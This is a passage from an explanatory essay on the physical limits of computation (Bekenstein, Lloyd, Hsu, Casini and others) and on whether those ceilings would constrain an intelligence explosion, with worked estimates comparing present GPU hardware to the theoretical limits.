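Lloyd estimated the memory of his one-kilogram laptop by calculating how much entropy a kilogram's worth of energy, E, would have if it filled the litre as radiation, rather than by using this figure. The radiation would have a temperature, T, of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. Its entropy would be 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.13 × 10^31 bits. This underestimates the maximum because other kinds of particle would add some entropy, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the total only tenfold.

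The radiation falls short of the Bekenstein bound by a factor of 75 billion because most of its photons have short wavelengths, and so high energies. The rough derivation above assumed that every photon has the longest wavelength that fits, and so the lowest energy. But only a handful of different waves that long fit into a litre, and photons in the same wave are identical, so adding more creates few new arrangements. Most of the photons need short wavelengths to produce many distinguishable arrangements. At Lloyd's temperature, a typical photon has a wavelength of about 10^-11 metres and some ten billion times the minimum energy.

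A memory made of radiation at half a billion degrees is impractical, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. He gives a much lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, which could store 10^25 bits at one bit each. Lloyd estimates that the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons could support about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 per second for the whole kilogram. That is ten orders of magnitude below the laptop's maximum speed. He thinks engineers may get closer to the limits on memory than to those on speed, since small quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei.

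| Storage considered | Greatest number of bits |
|---|---|
| Holographic bound for a litre, whatever its mass | 7 × 10^67 |
| Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in a litre | 1.6 × 10^42 |
| The same energy as hot radiation (Lloyd) | 2 × 10^31 |
| One bit per nucleus in a kilogram (Lloyd) | 10^25 |
| A kilogram compressed into a black hole (Lloyd) | 3.8 × 10^16 |

A black hole has the most entropy possible for its size, but the one-kilogram black hole in the last row has a radius of only 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly. For a fixed mass, that bound shrinks with the radius, so compression reduces memory.

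Treating 10^42 bits as the room left for growth overstates the capacity of solid matter by 17 orders of magnitude, which is 56 doublings, or more than a century of growth at one doubling every two years. The figure doesn't support an early ceiling either, because it gives almost no indication of how far below 10^42 bits memory will stop growing. The number of nuclei is more informative, but using it as a limit assumes that each nucleus stores a single bit.

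Capacity is also different from usable memory. Lloyd points out that a machine with 10^23 bits and an input/output rate of 10^12 bits per second would need thousands of years to read through its memory once. Such a machine would have to process most of its data where it is stored, with many parts working at the same time.

### What gravity does to speed

Gravity limits speed as well as memory. In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu combines the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the physicist Kip Thorne's hoop conjecture. He takes the theorem to imply that the maximum number of operations per second is proportional to energy. The conjecture is that a system becomes a black hole if its energy is squeezed into a region smaller than roughly its Schwarzschild radius, the radius of a black hole with that energy.

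Hsu uses Planck units, which measure length in Planck lengths, time in units of about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds and energy on a matching scale. In these units, and leaving out factors close to one, the argument takes two lines:

operations per unit time < energy,

energy < size.

The rate is therefore less than the width of the device, which is about V^(1/3), where V is its volume. A device with a thousand times the volume has only ten times the maximum rate. This is because the greatest mass a region can hold without collapsing is proportional to its width, so larger devices have to be less dense.

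For a litre, the maximum is about 2 × 10^76 operations per second, again with seven Earth masses inside. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram machine is far lower, at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hsu's bound would begin to affect machines of ordinary density only at astronomical sizes, shortly before they collapsed under their own weight. Hsu calls the limits that gravity sets "incredibly weak" from a practical point of view.

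He also checks the result against nature. If the number of independent parts in a region grew with its volume, the region would seem to need more operations to evolve than the bound permits. 't Hooft's count removes this conflict by limiting a region of size L, in Planck units, to at most about L^(3/2) such parts. Each changes at a rate of about L^(-1/2), so the total rate is L, as in Hsu's bound. A black hole has about L² parts that change at a rate of 1/L, so its total rate is also L.

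The check shows that the estimates are consistent, but they share some assumptions. Computer simulations and calculations of particle collisions support the hoop conjecture, but it remains unproven. Jordan's objection to Lloyd's speed limit also applies to Hsu's first step, so a machine like Jordan's could in principle exceed V^(1/3) operations per unit time.

### Too many kinds of particle

The most persistent challenge to the Bekenstein bound was the species problem. Suppose nature had n kinds of photon, identical except for a label, and a box contains one photon of unknown kind. The entropy is k ln n, but the energy is the same as if the kind were known. With enough kinds, the entropy exceeds any limit that depends only on energy and radius. For one photon of the longest wavelength that fits in the box, roughly 20,000 kinds would be enough to exceed the Bekenstein bound.

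One reply was that nature has only a few kinds of light particle. The bound then holds in practice, but only as an accident of particle physics. Donald Marolf, Djordje Minic and Simon Ross found a better answer in 2003. In quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, an observer who can examine only one region of empty space finds fluctuations there, including particles whose partners lie outside the region. Each additional kind of particle adds its own fluctuations. Witten explains that if there are enough kinds to threaten the bound, the region already contains an overwhelming number of these particles, so adding one more particle makes little difference to the entropy.

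Casini works through an example in which the particle's energy and position set the bound at 10 natural units of entropy, or about 14 bits. With a thousand kinds of particle, the extra particle adds ln 1,000, or about 7 units, which matches simple counting. With a billion kinds, simple counting gives about 21 units, which would break the bound, but the actual increase levels off at 10.

### Casini's proof and its limits

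Casini used the same idea to give the bound a precise meaning. The entropy of a region in quantum field theory is infinite, because fluctuations at its boundary contribute at arbitrarily small scales. These contributions are the same whether or not the region contains anything, so Casini subtracted the entropy of the empty region and kept the difference, ΔS.

Casini replaces the product of energy and radius in a similar way. From inside the region alone, the vacuum (empty space) looks like a system in thermal equilibrium. Its state is e^(−K) divided by a constant, where K plays the role of energy divided by temperature. He again subtracts the vacuum's value, leaving ΔK. If the region is half of space, K is 2π/ħc times the sum of the energy in each place multiplied by its distance from the boundary. For a compact object at a distance R from the boundary, ΔK is therefore about 2πRE/ħc, which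 is the right-hand side of Bekenstein's formula without the factor k.

The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how well an observer can distinguish one state from another. It is zero for identical states and never negative. If ρ is the state of the occupied region and σ is the state of the empty one, the relative entropy is the average of ln ρ − ln σ in the state ρ. Substituting the expression for the vacuum turns this into

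relative entropy = ΔK − ΔS,

with entropy measured without the factor k. Since the left side cannot be negative, ΔS cannot exceed ΔK. The proof does not depend on how many kinds of particle exist, and it needs no black holes. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the physics behind the bound is simply quantum mechanics and special relativity.

This proves a slightly different statement from Bekenstein's original. Witten notes that Casini defined a substitute for the product RE, not for R and E separately. The substitute has the familiar form only in favourable cases, such as a compact object well inside half of space. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret ΔS as an amount of stored information. David Blanco and Casini later found a version without this drawback. Casini also assumes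 a fixed background space, so his result does not cover matter dense enough to bend space substantially, but a kilogram in a litre is far less dense than that.

In *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, Longo (2024) proved a related result that keeps radius and energy separate. If a disturbance of the vacuum lies within a region of width 2R, its relative entropy is at most 2πR times its energy, in units where ħ and c are one. This limits how distinguishable the region is from empty space, not its entropy. Longo writes that a complete and general derivation of Bekenstein's original inequality is still missing. Real quantum systems rarely have sharp edges, and *Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States* (2025) extends the result to a wider class of states, up to a small tolerance. According to *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026), the known bounds for disturbances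 that are only approximately confined are weaker than Longo's.

These gaps make little difference to the argument about computers. None of them gives reason to think that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could hold much more than 10^42 bits of ordinary data, and known ways of storing data fall so far below the bound that changing it by a factor of two or ten would not matter.

### Which kinds of information the bound limits

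In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) examine the common interpretation of the Bekenstein bound as a limit on information of every kind. They call this interpretation folklore and test it by asking how much one person can communicate to another. The sender, Alice, is at rest and can act anywhere in space. The receiver, Bob, accelerates forever, so signals from part of space never reach him. His acceleration also makes empty space appear warm to him, and this warmth, called Unruh radiation, adds noise to Alice's messages. Alice encodes a message by choosing which of d kinds of particle to create.

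Hayden and Wang find that the number of ordinary bits or qubits Bob can receive obeys the bound, however large d is. But the bound fails for a more unusual resource called the zero-bit. Zero-bits let Bob test whether any candidate message matches the one Alice sent, but they don't let him read out the whole message. The number of zero-bits per particle is at least log₂ d, even when noise prevents almost all ordinary communication, so the species problem is real for zero-bits because their number grows without limit as d increases.

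Zero-bits can deliver ordinary bits if Alice and Bob already share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot reproduce. Each ordinary bit takes one zero-bit and one entangled pair. The original calculation left out the entangled particles, which are also a physical resource. Once Hayden and Wang include them, the total is consistent with the bound again.

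The violation also depends on Alice's freedom to act anywhere. Using Blanco and Casini's version of the bound, Hayden and Wang show that if Alice and Bob are both confined to suitable regions, every kind of capacity they consider, including zero-bit capacity, is at most 2πLE/ħc, where L is the width of the overlap between the regions and E is the energy of the signal. An example by Don Page shows that confining Alice alone is not enough. Suppose Alice usually leaves space empty and creates a disturbance only with a small probability p. The average energy is proportional to p, but the information is roughly proportional to p ln(1/p), so the information per joule grows without limit as p shrinks. Bob can collect this information if he has access to all of space.

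A computer writes to and reads from its memory inside its own casing, so it most resembles the case where both Alice and Bob are confined. The comparison is not exact, because Hayden and Wang proved their result for an idealized arrangement of overlapping half-spaces. Still, a machine that has to store and retrieve its own data probably cannot use zero-bits to exceed the bound.

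## The view that a finite ceiling ends the explosion

An AI can get more computation from each kilogram of matter, up to an ultimate limit, or acquire more matter, until the accessible supply runs out. Even if it does both, its computing power eventually has to stop growing.

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Palm Computing and later the brain-research company Numenta, made this argument briefly in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity (June 2008). He said that a self-improving computer would hit a ceiling because "in the end there are limits to how big and fast computers can run", and that self-improvement would only get it there a bit sooner. He reasoned that exponential growth needs exponentially growing supplies of matter, energy and time.

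For most of the history of computing, that last claim was wrong. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) cites Koomey's law, under which the number of computations per joule has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. Fifty years at that pace multiply the computation from one joule by about three billion. Hawkins's claim becomes true only when efficiency stops improving, so his argument needs a limit on efficiency as well as on resources. He expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon, and denied only the runaway growth. One of his reasons, that intelligence depends heavily on experience and training, has little to do with physics.

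Walsh lists several physical laws that any thinking machine must obey. It cannot travel faster than light, determine both a particle's position and momentum exactly, or predict when an atom will decay. He grants that these limits are probably well above the brain's, but sees little reason to assume that they are far above human intelligence.

Walsh adds that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential improvement in hardware barely helps, which makes a distant ceiling look closer. If a machine has to search every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine 10^40 times faster can handle only about 133 more choices in the same time. This calculation applies to exhaustive search. Walsh acknowledges that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well in practice, but he expects even those to fail on some problems.

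*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, accepts that computation has physical limits. It quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who cites Bremermann, Bekenstein, Lloyd and others for limits that no future hardware will overcome. Both sides of the debate over the singularity can therefore accept that there is a ceiling.

### Infinite growth in finite time

Hutter's claim that physics will probably rule out a singularity applies only to one "in the strict mathematical sense". Some physical theories, taken alone, would allow such a singularity because they permit a Zeno machine, which completes infinitely many steps in one second by taking half a second for the first step, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on.

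Quantum mechanics and gravity together rule out a Zeno machine, in which each step takes half as long as the one before, at least if every step takes the machine to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan's design avoids that condition. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, halving the duration of a step doubles the energy it needs. A Zeno machine in a one-litre box would complete 253 steps, but the 254th would need about 5 × 10^42 joules, enough energy to collapse the box into a black hole.

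Hutter does not think a finite ceiling settles much, because present computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still change the world enough to look like a singularity. If engineering problems stopped the process much earlier, he thinks the result might look more like the Industrial Revolution, which by the economist Robin Hanson's estimate cut the economy's doubling time from 900 years to 15.

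Many believers in a singularity predict only exponential growth, such as 2^t, which is finite at every moment. Walsh contrasts this with 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Whether growth reaches infinity can also depend on the scale. In Hutter's example, a chess program's skill rises steadily towards perfect play, which scores 1. If skill is instead measured as 1/(1 − score), it goes to infinity, although the program has only made the last small improvements to its chess.

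In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the singularity, suggests a way around any ceiling. If a future civilization could colonize other universes, its intelligence could exceed any specific finite level, which he compares to a singularity in a mathematical function. The comparison fails because 2^t also eventually exceeds every finite level, yet it has no singularity. Kurzweil calls the idea speculative, and nobody knows whether travel to other universes is possible.

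### Roberts's black hole

Roberts asks how many graphics processing units (GPUs) could be piled together before they became a black hole. GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models. He expects other obstacles to come first. If each generation of AI supercomputer costs ten times as much as the last, he estimates that about five more generations would bring the price to the output of the world economy. A million servers with eight GPUs each would draw as much power as New York City does at its summer peak. He then supposes that a superintelligent AI has overcome these obstacles and is turning whole planets into GPUs.

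His unit is an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, a mass of 130 kilograms and a volume of 0.15 cubic metres. Its density, ρ, is about 870 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly less than that of water. If N servers form a ball, its mass grows as N but its radius only as N^(1/3). The radius of a black hole grows in proportion to its mass, so at some N it must catch up with the radius of the ball. That happens when

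R = 2GM/c², where M = (4/3)πR³ρ.

Solving for the radius gives

R = √(3c²/8πGρ) ≈ 4.3 × 10^11 metres,

almost three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The ball then has a mass of 2.9 × 10^38 kilograms, or about 150 million Suns. Dividing by 130 kilograms and multiplying by eight gives 1.8 × 10^37 GPUs, in line with Roberts's figure of roughly 10^37. For comparison, he puts the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 10^4.

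The arithmetic is right, but 10^37 is a poor estimate of where self-improvement would stop. A solid ball of servers would fail much earlier, because at about 2 × 10^20 GPUs it would have a radius of 1,000 kilometres and a central pressure of about a thousand atmospheres, enough to crush the servers there. Builders could avoid this by spreading the servers out in space, which would also let them have more servers before collapse. Placing them ten times as far apart cuts the average density by a factor of 1,000 and raises the collapse limit by a factor of 32, but lengthens signal delays. Raw material would run short before the collapse limit was reached in any case. The Earth's entire mass would make only about 4 × 10^23 GPUs, and the Sun's would make about 10^29.

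Roberts thinks the physical limit likely doesn't matter in practice if AI is a technology, even an extremely transformative one, but likely does matter to people who imagine AI as an "infinitely powerful god". He takes a list of powers that worried people attribute to such an AI and asks whether 10^37 GPUs would permit any that 10^36 would not. People already reason and do science without any GPUs, so he doubts that the limit rules out an AI that answers any question or makes great scientific discoveries. He leaves open whether it rules out creating artificial life or simulating a person so accurately that the person could not tell.

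A rough calculation suggests that the limit permits the simulations as well. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for a human brain, and one of the GPUs in Roberts's server performs about 10^15. A billion simulated people would then need at most about ten billion GPUs, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the point of collapse. A perfect simulation might need far more computation than these estimates, but the limit leaves a great deal of room. The black hole limit rules out unlimited computation, but it gives no reason to remove anything else from Roberts's list, despite his hope that physical constraints will cut off the more extreme AI risks.

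### Dates from steady doubling

A ceiling sounds more relevant when it comes with a date. The usual method is to extrapolate Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people often extend to computing power in general. One order of magnitude takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings. The time left is therefore

years = (orders of magnitude remaining) × 3.32 × (doubling time in years).

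In 2009 Levitin told Physics Today that Moore's law would reach the quantum limit in about 75 to 80 years, a forecast that does not appear in his paper with Toffoli. He and Toffoli were comparing operations per second *per unit of energy*, and they put a perfect quantum computer a factor of 10^16 ahead of the fastest processors of the time. That factor is 53 doublings, which take 80 years at 18 months each, or 106 years at two years each, the pace the article gives for Moore's law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Levitin's estimate extremely optimistic and doubted that Moore's law would last more than another 20 years.

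Lloyd considered the maximum speed of a whole one-kilogram machine, including the energy in its mass. Computers in 2000 were 40 orders of magnitude slower than this limit. He estimated that Moore's law would close the gap in 250 years, but considered it highly unlikely that the trend would continue for so long.

Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* covers the longest period, estimating the total number of bits any observer can process in the entire future of the universe. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, an observer can never reach anything beyond a horizon about 14 billion light years away. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back to the observer. Radiation can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region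 with an eighth of the volume, and it loses an average of seven-eighths of its energy to the expansion of space on the way. The observer therefore collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

The horizon also gives empty space a temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes energy. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing each bit at this temperature, T, takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so the available energy is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Computers that stayed near the distant matter and sent home only their results would process about a sixth as many bits, because each would eventually lose contact. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion increases over time, the limits are much tighter.

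Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show the calculation, but getting from a single bit to 1.35 × 10^120 bits takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. Starting from one bit overstates the time left, because every factor of ten that computers have already achieved takes five years off the total.

| Estimate | Quantity that keeps doubling | Orders of magnitude left | Years, doubling every 18 months | Years, doubling every 2 years |
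|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitin in Physics Today | Operations per second per unit of energy | 16 | 80 | 106 |
| Roberts (who gives no date) | GPUs in one place, starting from GPT-4's 10^4 | 33 | 164 | 219 |
| Lloyd | Operations per second from one kilogram | 40 | 199 | 266 |
| Krauss and Starkman | Total bits ever processed, starting from one | 120 | 599 | 798 |

The 80-year and 600-year figures are compatible because Levitin's is for a device with a fixed amount of energy, while Krauss and Starkman's is for a civilization that collects all the energy it can ever reach. But steady doubling could not continue for the full 600 years. Some of that energy is up to seven billion light years away, and machines that set out today will have traveled less than 600 light years by then. Long before that, the speed of light would make growth slower than exponential.

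All these dates depend on the assumption of a constant doubling time. An intelligence explosion would shorten that time, so the dates can't be used to predict when a self-improving AI would reach a ceiling.

### A growth curve that missed infinity

A finite ceiling does mean that any model in which computation reaches infinity must fail before it gets there. Demography offers a well-documented example of such a failure. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve was a hyperbola,

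N = C/(t₀ − t),

where N is the population, C is a constant and t₀ is the fatal date. Populations follow such a curve if the growth rate per person rises in proportion to the number of people, a feedback much like the one in the speed explosion. Von Foerster did not take the result literally, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, and used it to get attention.

On the predicted date there were a little over eight billion people. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N against time, where N is population, to find when growth stopped being hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on this plot, reaching zero at t₀. The data followed a nearly straight line towards zero in 2030 from soon after 1700 until 2000, then bent away from it. Yakovenko's new curve peaks at 8.2 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity,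 though it is also an extrapolation and could prove wrong too.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation, in which the growth rate per person is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is a positive constant. Replacing e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky produces von Foerster's curve, but this approximation is accurate only while Ky is small, so it fails as the population grows toward infinity. This failure doesn't explain why growth slowed, because e^(Ky) is always larger than 1 + Ky and the full equation therefore reaches infinity even sooner.

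Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, a cause that appears in neither equation, and it slowed long before the planet ran out of room. Between 1700 and 2000, the population grew about tenfold. Someone in 1700 who rejected the hyperbola because no population can be infinite would have been right, but that argument would not have warned them of the tenfold increase.

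## The view that the ceiling is too distant to matter

Hutter, Chalmers and Loosemore all accept that computing power must stop growing somewhere. They would not dispute Roberts's claim, in an essay for Sequoia Capital, that any superintelligence is subject to the physical limits of computation. But they argue that these limits are so far above present machines and human brains that AI could change the world almost beyond recognition without coming near the limits. Whether they are right depends on how much growth an explosion requires and how close to the limits machines can get.

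### How much growth an explosion requires

Chalmers points out that speed and intelligence could not rise forever even in a classical universe, if its energy were finite. But his conclusion doesn't depend on infinite growth. The proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1^49 is about 107. A limit that took effect only at the 60th generation would not affect his argument.

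He considers three ways the process could fail from within: humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. Physics bears mainly on the first, and he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to any physical limit. He considers the third, diminishing returns, the most serious. He also says that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. He expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI, but gives no figures.

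Loosemore, writing with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sets the threshold for an explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A rise that took a century would still count, because the world would be very different for the rest of history. Loosemore thinks the first doubling might take two months if the AI runs on ordinary hardware, or five years if it needs a rare supercomputer. If every doubling took as long as the first, a thousandfold rise, which is ten doublings, would take 20 months or 50 years. He does not discuss rises of a million or a trillion times because he thinks no present analysis of them could reach sensible conclusions.

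Loosemore's physical argument starts from the slowness of neurons, which exchange signals about once a millisecond. Evolution had to build them from fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates, and he calls a thousandfold speedup from silicon and copper a conservative estimate. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the brain's design were already so close to the limit set by the speed of light that this speedup was impossible. Light is fast enough to allow the speedup, since it travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than the brain would exchange signals about every microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building.

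Existing hardware provides more direct evidence. NVIDIA lists a speed of 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per second, in eight-bit arithmetic, for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs now on sale. One rack does the raw computation of 126 to 1,260 human brains, by the estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second per brain that Hutter cites. If those estimates are right, a machine with a thousand times the brain's computing power is physically possible. The comparison is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because performing a thousand times as many multiplications does not make a rack a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

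A weaker point in Loosemore's picture of a thousand years of science arriving in one year, as he acknowledges, is that experiments would have to keep up. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for crystals to grow or patients to recover, and nothing can shorten the wait, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. He answers that a more intelligent experimenter might get the same information from a quicker experiment. He also observes that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about the slowness of nature. This is decent evidence that more thinking would speed up research, but not that it would do so a thousandfold.

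In a later reply to critics, Chalmers considers the possibility that human brains already use close to the best possible algorithms. Greater speed and numbers might still produce a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He suggests that this being would differ from a human at least as much as a human differs from a dog. Five years is about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, so each simulated genius would have to think 160 million times faster than a person, which is 27 doublings. At that rate the speed of light starts to matter, because the interval between signals would be about six trillionths of a second, in which light travels two millimetres. Each genius would have to fit into roughly that space, or consist of parts that rarely need to communicate.

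### The distance from a present machine

Comparing a real machine with Lloyd's limits requires converting FLOPs into the elementary logical operations that Lloyd counts. The number of logical operations per FLOP depends on the precision of the numbers. Long multiplication of two numbers with n binary digits takes about n² AND operations and about n² one-digit additions. Each addition takes around five logical operations, so the total is about 6n². Eight-bit floating-point numbers have up to four significant binary digits, so multiplying two of them takes about 100 operations, while 32-bit numbers have 24, which brings the total to about 3,500. Aligning the numbers and adding up the results takes additional operations.

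The table below assumes 1,000 logical operations per FLOP. This is probably too many for eight-bit arithmetic, so the table probably overstates the machine's speed and understates the gap.

The machine is the Vera Rubin rack. According to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, it measures 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres, a volume of 1,656 litres. NVIDIA does not list its mass, but HPE gives about 3,300 pounds, or 1,500 kilograms, for a rack of the previous generation. With that mass, the speed per kilogram is

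(1.26 × 10^18 × 1,000) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 8.4 × 10^17 logical operations per second.

The GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory, which is 1.66 × 10^14 bits, or 10^11 bits per litre. The rack weighs about 0.9 kilograms per litre, close enough to Lloyd's kilogram in a litre for a fair comparison.

| | Operations per second per kilogram | Orders of magnitude above the rack | Bits per litre | Orders of magnitude above the rack |
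|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack | 8.4 × 10^17 | – | 1.0 × 10^11 | – |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | 22 | 10^25 | 14 |
| Ultimate limit (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 33 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 20 |

The uncertain inputs hardly affect the result. Assuming 100 or 10,000 logical operations per FLOP changes the ultimate gap in speed to 34 or 32 orders of magnitude. The H200 NVL, an older product with a published mass, gives similar figures. This single GPU card weighs 1.28 kilograms and has a volume of 1.26 litres, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA H200 NVL 141GB*, so it is close to the size of Lloyd's laptop. Based on NVIDIA's listed speed and memory, it performs about 1.3 × 10^18 logical operations per second per kilogram and stores 9 × 10^11 bits per litre. The card does slightly better than the newer rack because its weight and volume exclude the power supplies, processors and plumbing it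 needs to run.

The performance of present hardware would have to double about 73 times to reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and about 109 times to reach the ultimate limit. Even at the ordinary-matter rate, the planet-sized computer Hutter imagines would perform 6 × 10^64 operations per second.

### What a ceiling does to accelerating growth

Both Chalmers and Hutter quote a version of the speed explosion that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, with the same series of ever-shorter doublings that ends after four years. After n doublings the machines are 2^n times as fast as at the start, and the time left is

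4/2^n years.

If a physical limit stops the process after a certain number of doublings, the formula gives the moment when this happens.

| Doublings before the ceiling | Final speed, compared with the start | Time left in the four years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 times | 11 days |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.4 days |
| 20 | about a million times | 2 minutes |
| 100 | about 10^30 times | 10^-22 seconds |

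Growth follows the same course as it would without a ceiling until it reaches one, so an outside observer could not distinguish a ceiling 100 doublings away from no ceiling.

The machines would also reach a ceiling seven doublings up very late in the four years, but it would greatly affect what followed. They would stay at 128 times their original speed and need almost eight years to do a thousand years' worth of thinking. With a ceiling ten doublings up they would need about one year, and with a ceiling 100 doublings up, far less than a trillionth of a second. So physics could make an explosion much milder, but only if the limit were within a few doublings of the starting point, and the table of distances puts it at least 73 doublings away.

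Intelligence might also keep growing after speed reaches its limit. In Chalmers's version of the series, each generation is 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast. Suppose speed stops rising after seven doublings but intelligence keeps improving at the same rate per generation. Each further generation then takes 5.7 days, which is two years of work at 128 times the original speed. The 49th generation, the first to exceed a hundred times the original intelligence, arrives about eight months after the original four years end. This assumes that intelligence can keep rising without faster hardware, for example through better software.

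The series leaves out most of what progress requires, because it treats thinking time as the only input and assumes that doublings never get harder. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considers how the pace of Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers. He guesses that the doubling time would go from 18 months to 17 or 19, because computing power is not the scarce resource in chip design. Faster computers would speed up an AI's thinking, unlike that of the human engineers in this example, but someone would still have to build the chips.

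Suppose that manufacturing each new generation takes three months, however quickly the AI designs it. Ten doublings then take six and a half years, and a hundred take 29 years. Growth settles at one doubling every three months, which is extremely fast but never infinite.

Rising difficulty can matter even more. If each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, doubling number n + 1 takes

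2 × (r/2)^n years.

With r = 1.5, the infinite series still finishes, but in eight years instead of four. With r = 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did before AI took over. With r = 3, the first ten doublings take 227 years. Most people would not call that an explosion, but the ceiling may still be a hundred doublings away, since r cannot be inferred from the distance to the ceiling.

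These variations also show that a ceiling many orders of magnitude away could be reached soon. Hutter cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that an economy run by machines might double every month, or even every week. If computing power per kilogram doubled every month, it would reach the ordinary-matter figure in about six years. People who expect very fast growth therefore have more reason to care where it ends than people who expect Moore's law to continue at its old pace.

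### Why distance is not the same as headroom

The reply is strong because an intelligence explosion would need to cover only a small part of the distance to the physical limit, but it assumes that machines can cover even that part. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second, much as they did in the 1960s. Air resistance, fuel costs and noise have kept them from flying much faster, even though the speed of light is more than a million times higher. Similarly, the distance to the ultimate limit on computation shows only that this limit won't stop progress soon.

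The top of the range is the least believable part. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have to turn all its mass into controllable energy and also get rid of its errors. He supposes that it radiates the erroneous bits from its surface at its working temperature of more than half a billion degrees. Even then, it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations, and a device the size of a milk carton would have 4 × 10^26 watts flowing through it, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

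Without the 11 orders of magnitude that depend on such a machine, 22 remain between the rack and ordinary matter. Sandberg (2018) notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that a machine made of molecules cannot switch more than about 10^15 times per second, because the energies involved would exceed those of its chemical bonds and it would start to fall apart. He estimates that present computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly. The other 17 must therefore come from having more parts working at once, until every atomic nucleus in the kilogram holds a bit and takes part in the computation.

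Nobody knows how to build such a solid, supply it with power or get data in and out of it. Even at the Landauer limit, one kilogram of it would give off more than a hundred times the power Earth receives from the Sun if it erased one bit per operation. Parallel parts help only with work that can be divided up. For a task in which each step depends on the one before, the remaining room for improvement may be only five orders of magnitude in switching speed, or about 17 doublings.

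Sandberg is nevertheless optimistic. He reports a statistical forecast of computing speed per dollar that assumes growth follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. The median forecast is a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude, with a 95% chance of at least a factor of 100,000. These figures deserve little weight. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same whether it will level off soon or much later, so data from a period of steady growth are a poor guide to the height of the plateau. The forecast also doesn't include how anyone would build the machines.

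None of this refutes Loosemore or Chalmers, because a thousandfold rise takes only ten of the 73 doublings. Seventeen doublings of switching speed would be more than enough, if engineers could achieve them. But the distance to the limit doesn't show that even ten are achievable. Evidence for that has to come from working devices and known methods of improving them, and some of it is good. A single Rubin GPU, for example, performs about ten times as many eight-bit FLOPs per second as an H200 NVL, without coming close to atomic-scale computing.

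A builder can also get more computation by using more chips, even if the chips don't improve. NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which performs about 550 times as many operations per second as one rack. A thousand times as much computation as that, with the same chips, would take 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity consumption.

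## The view that practical limits bind first

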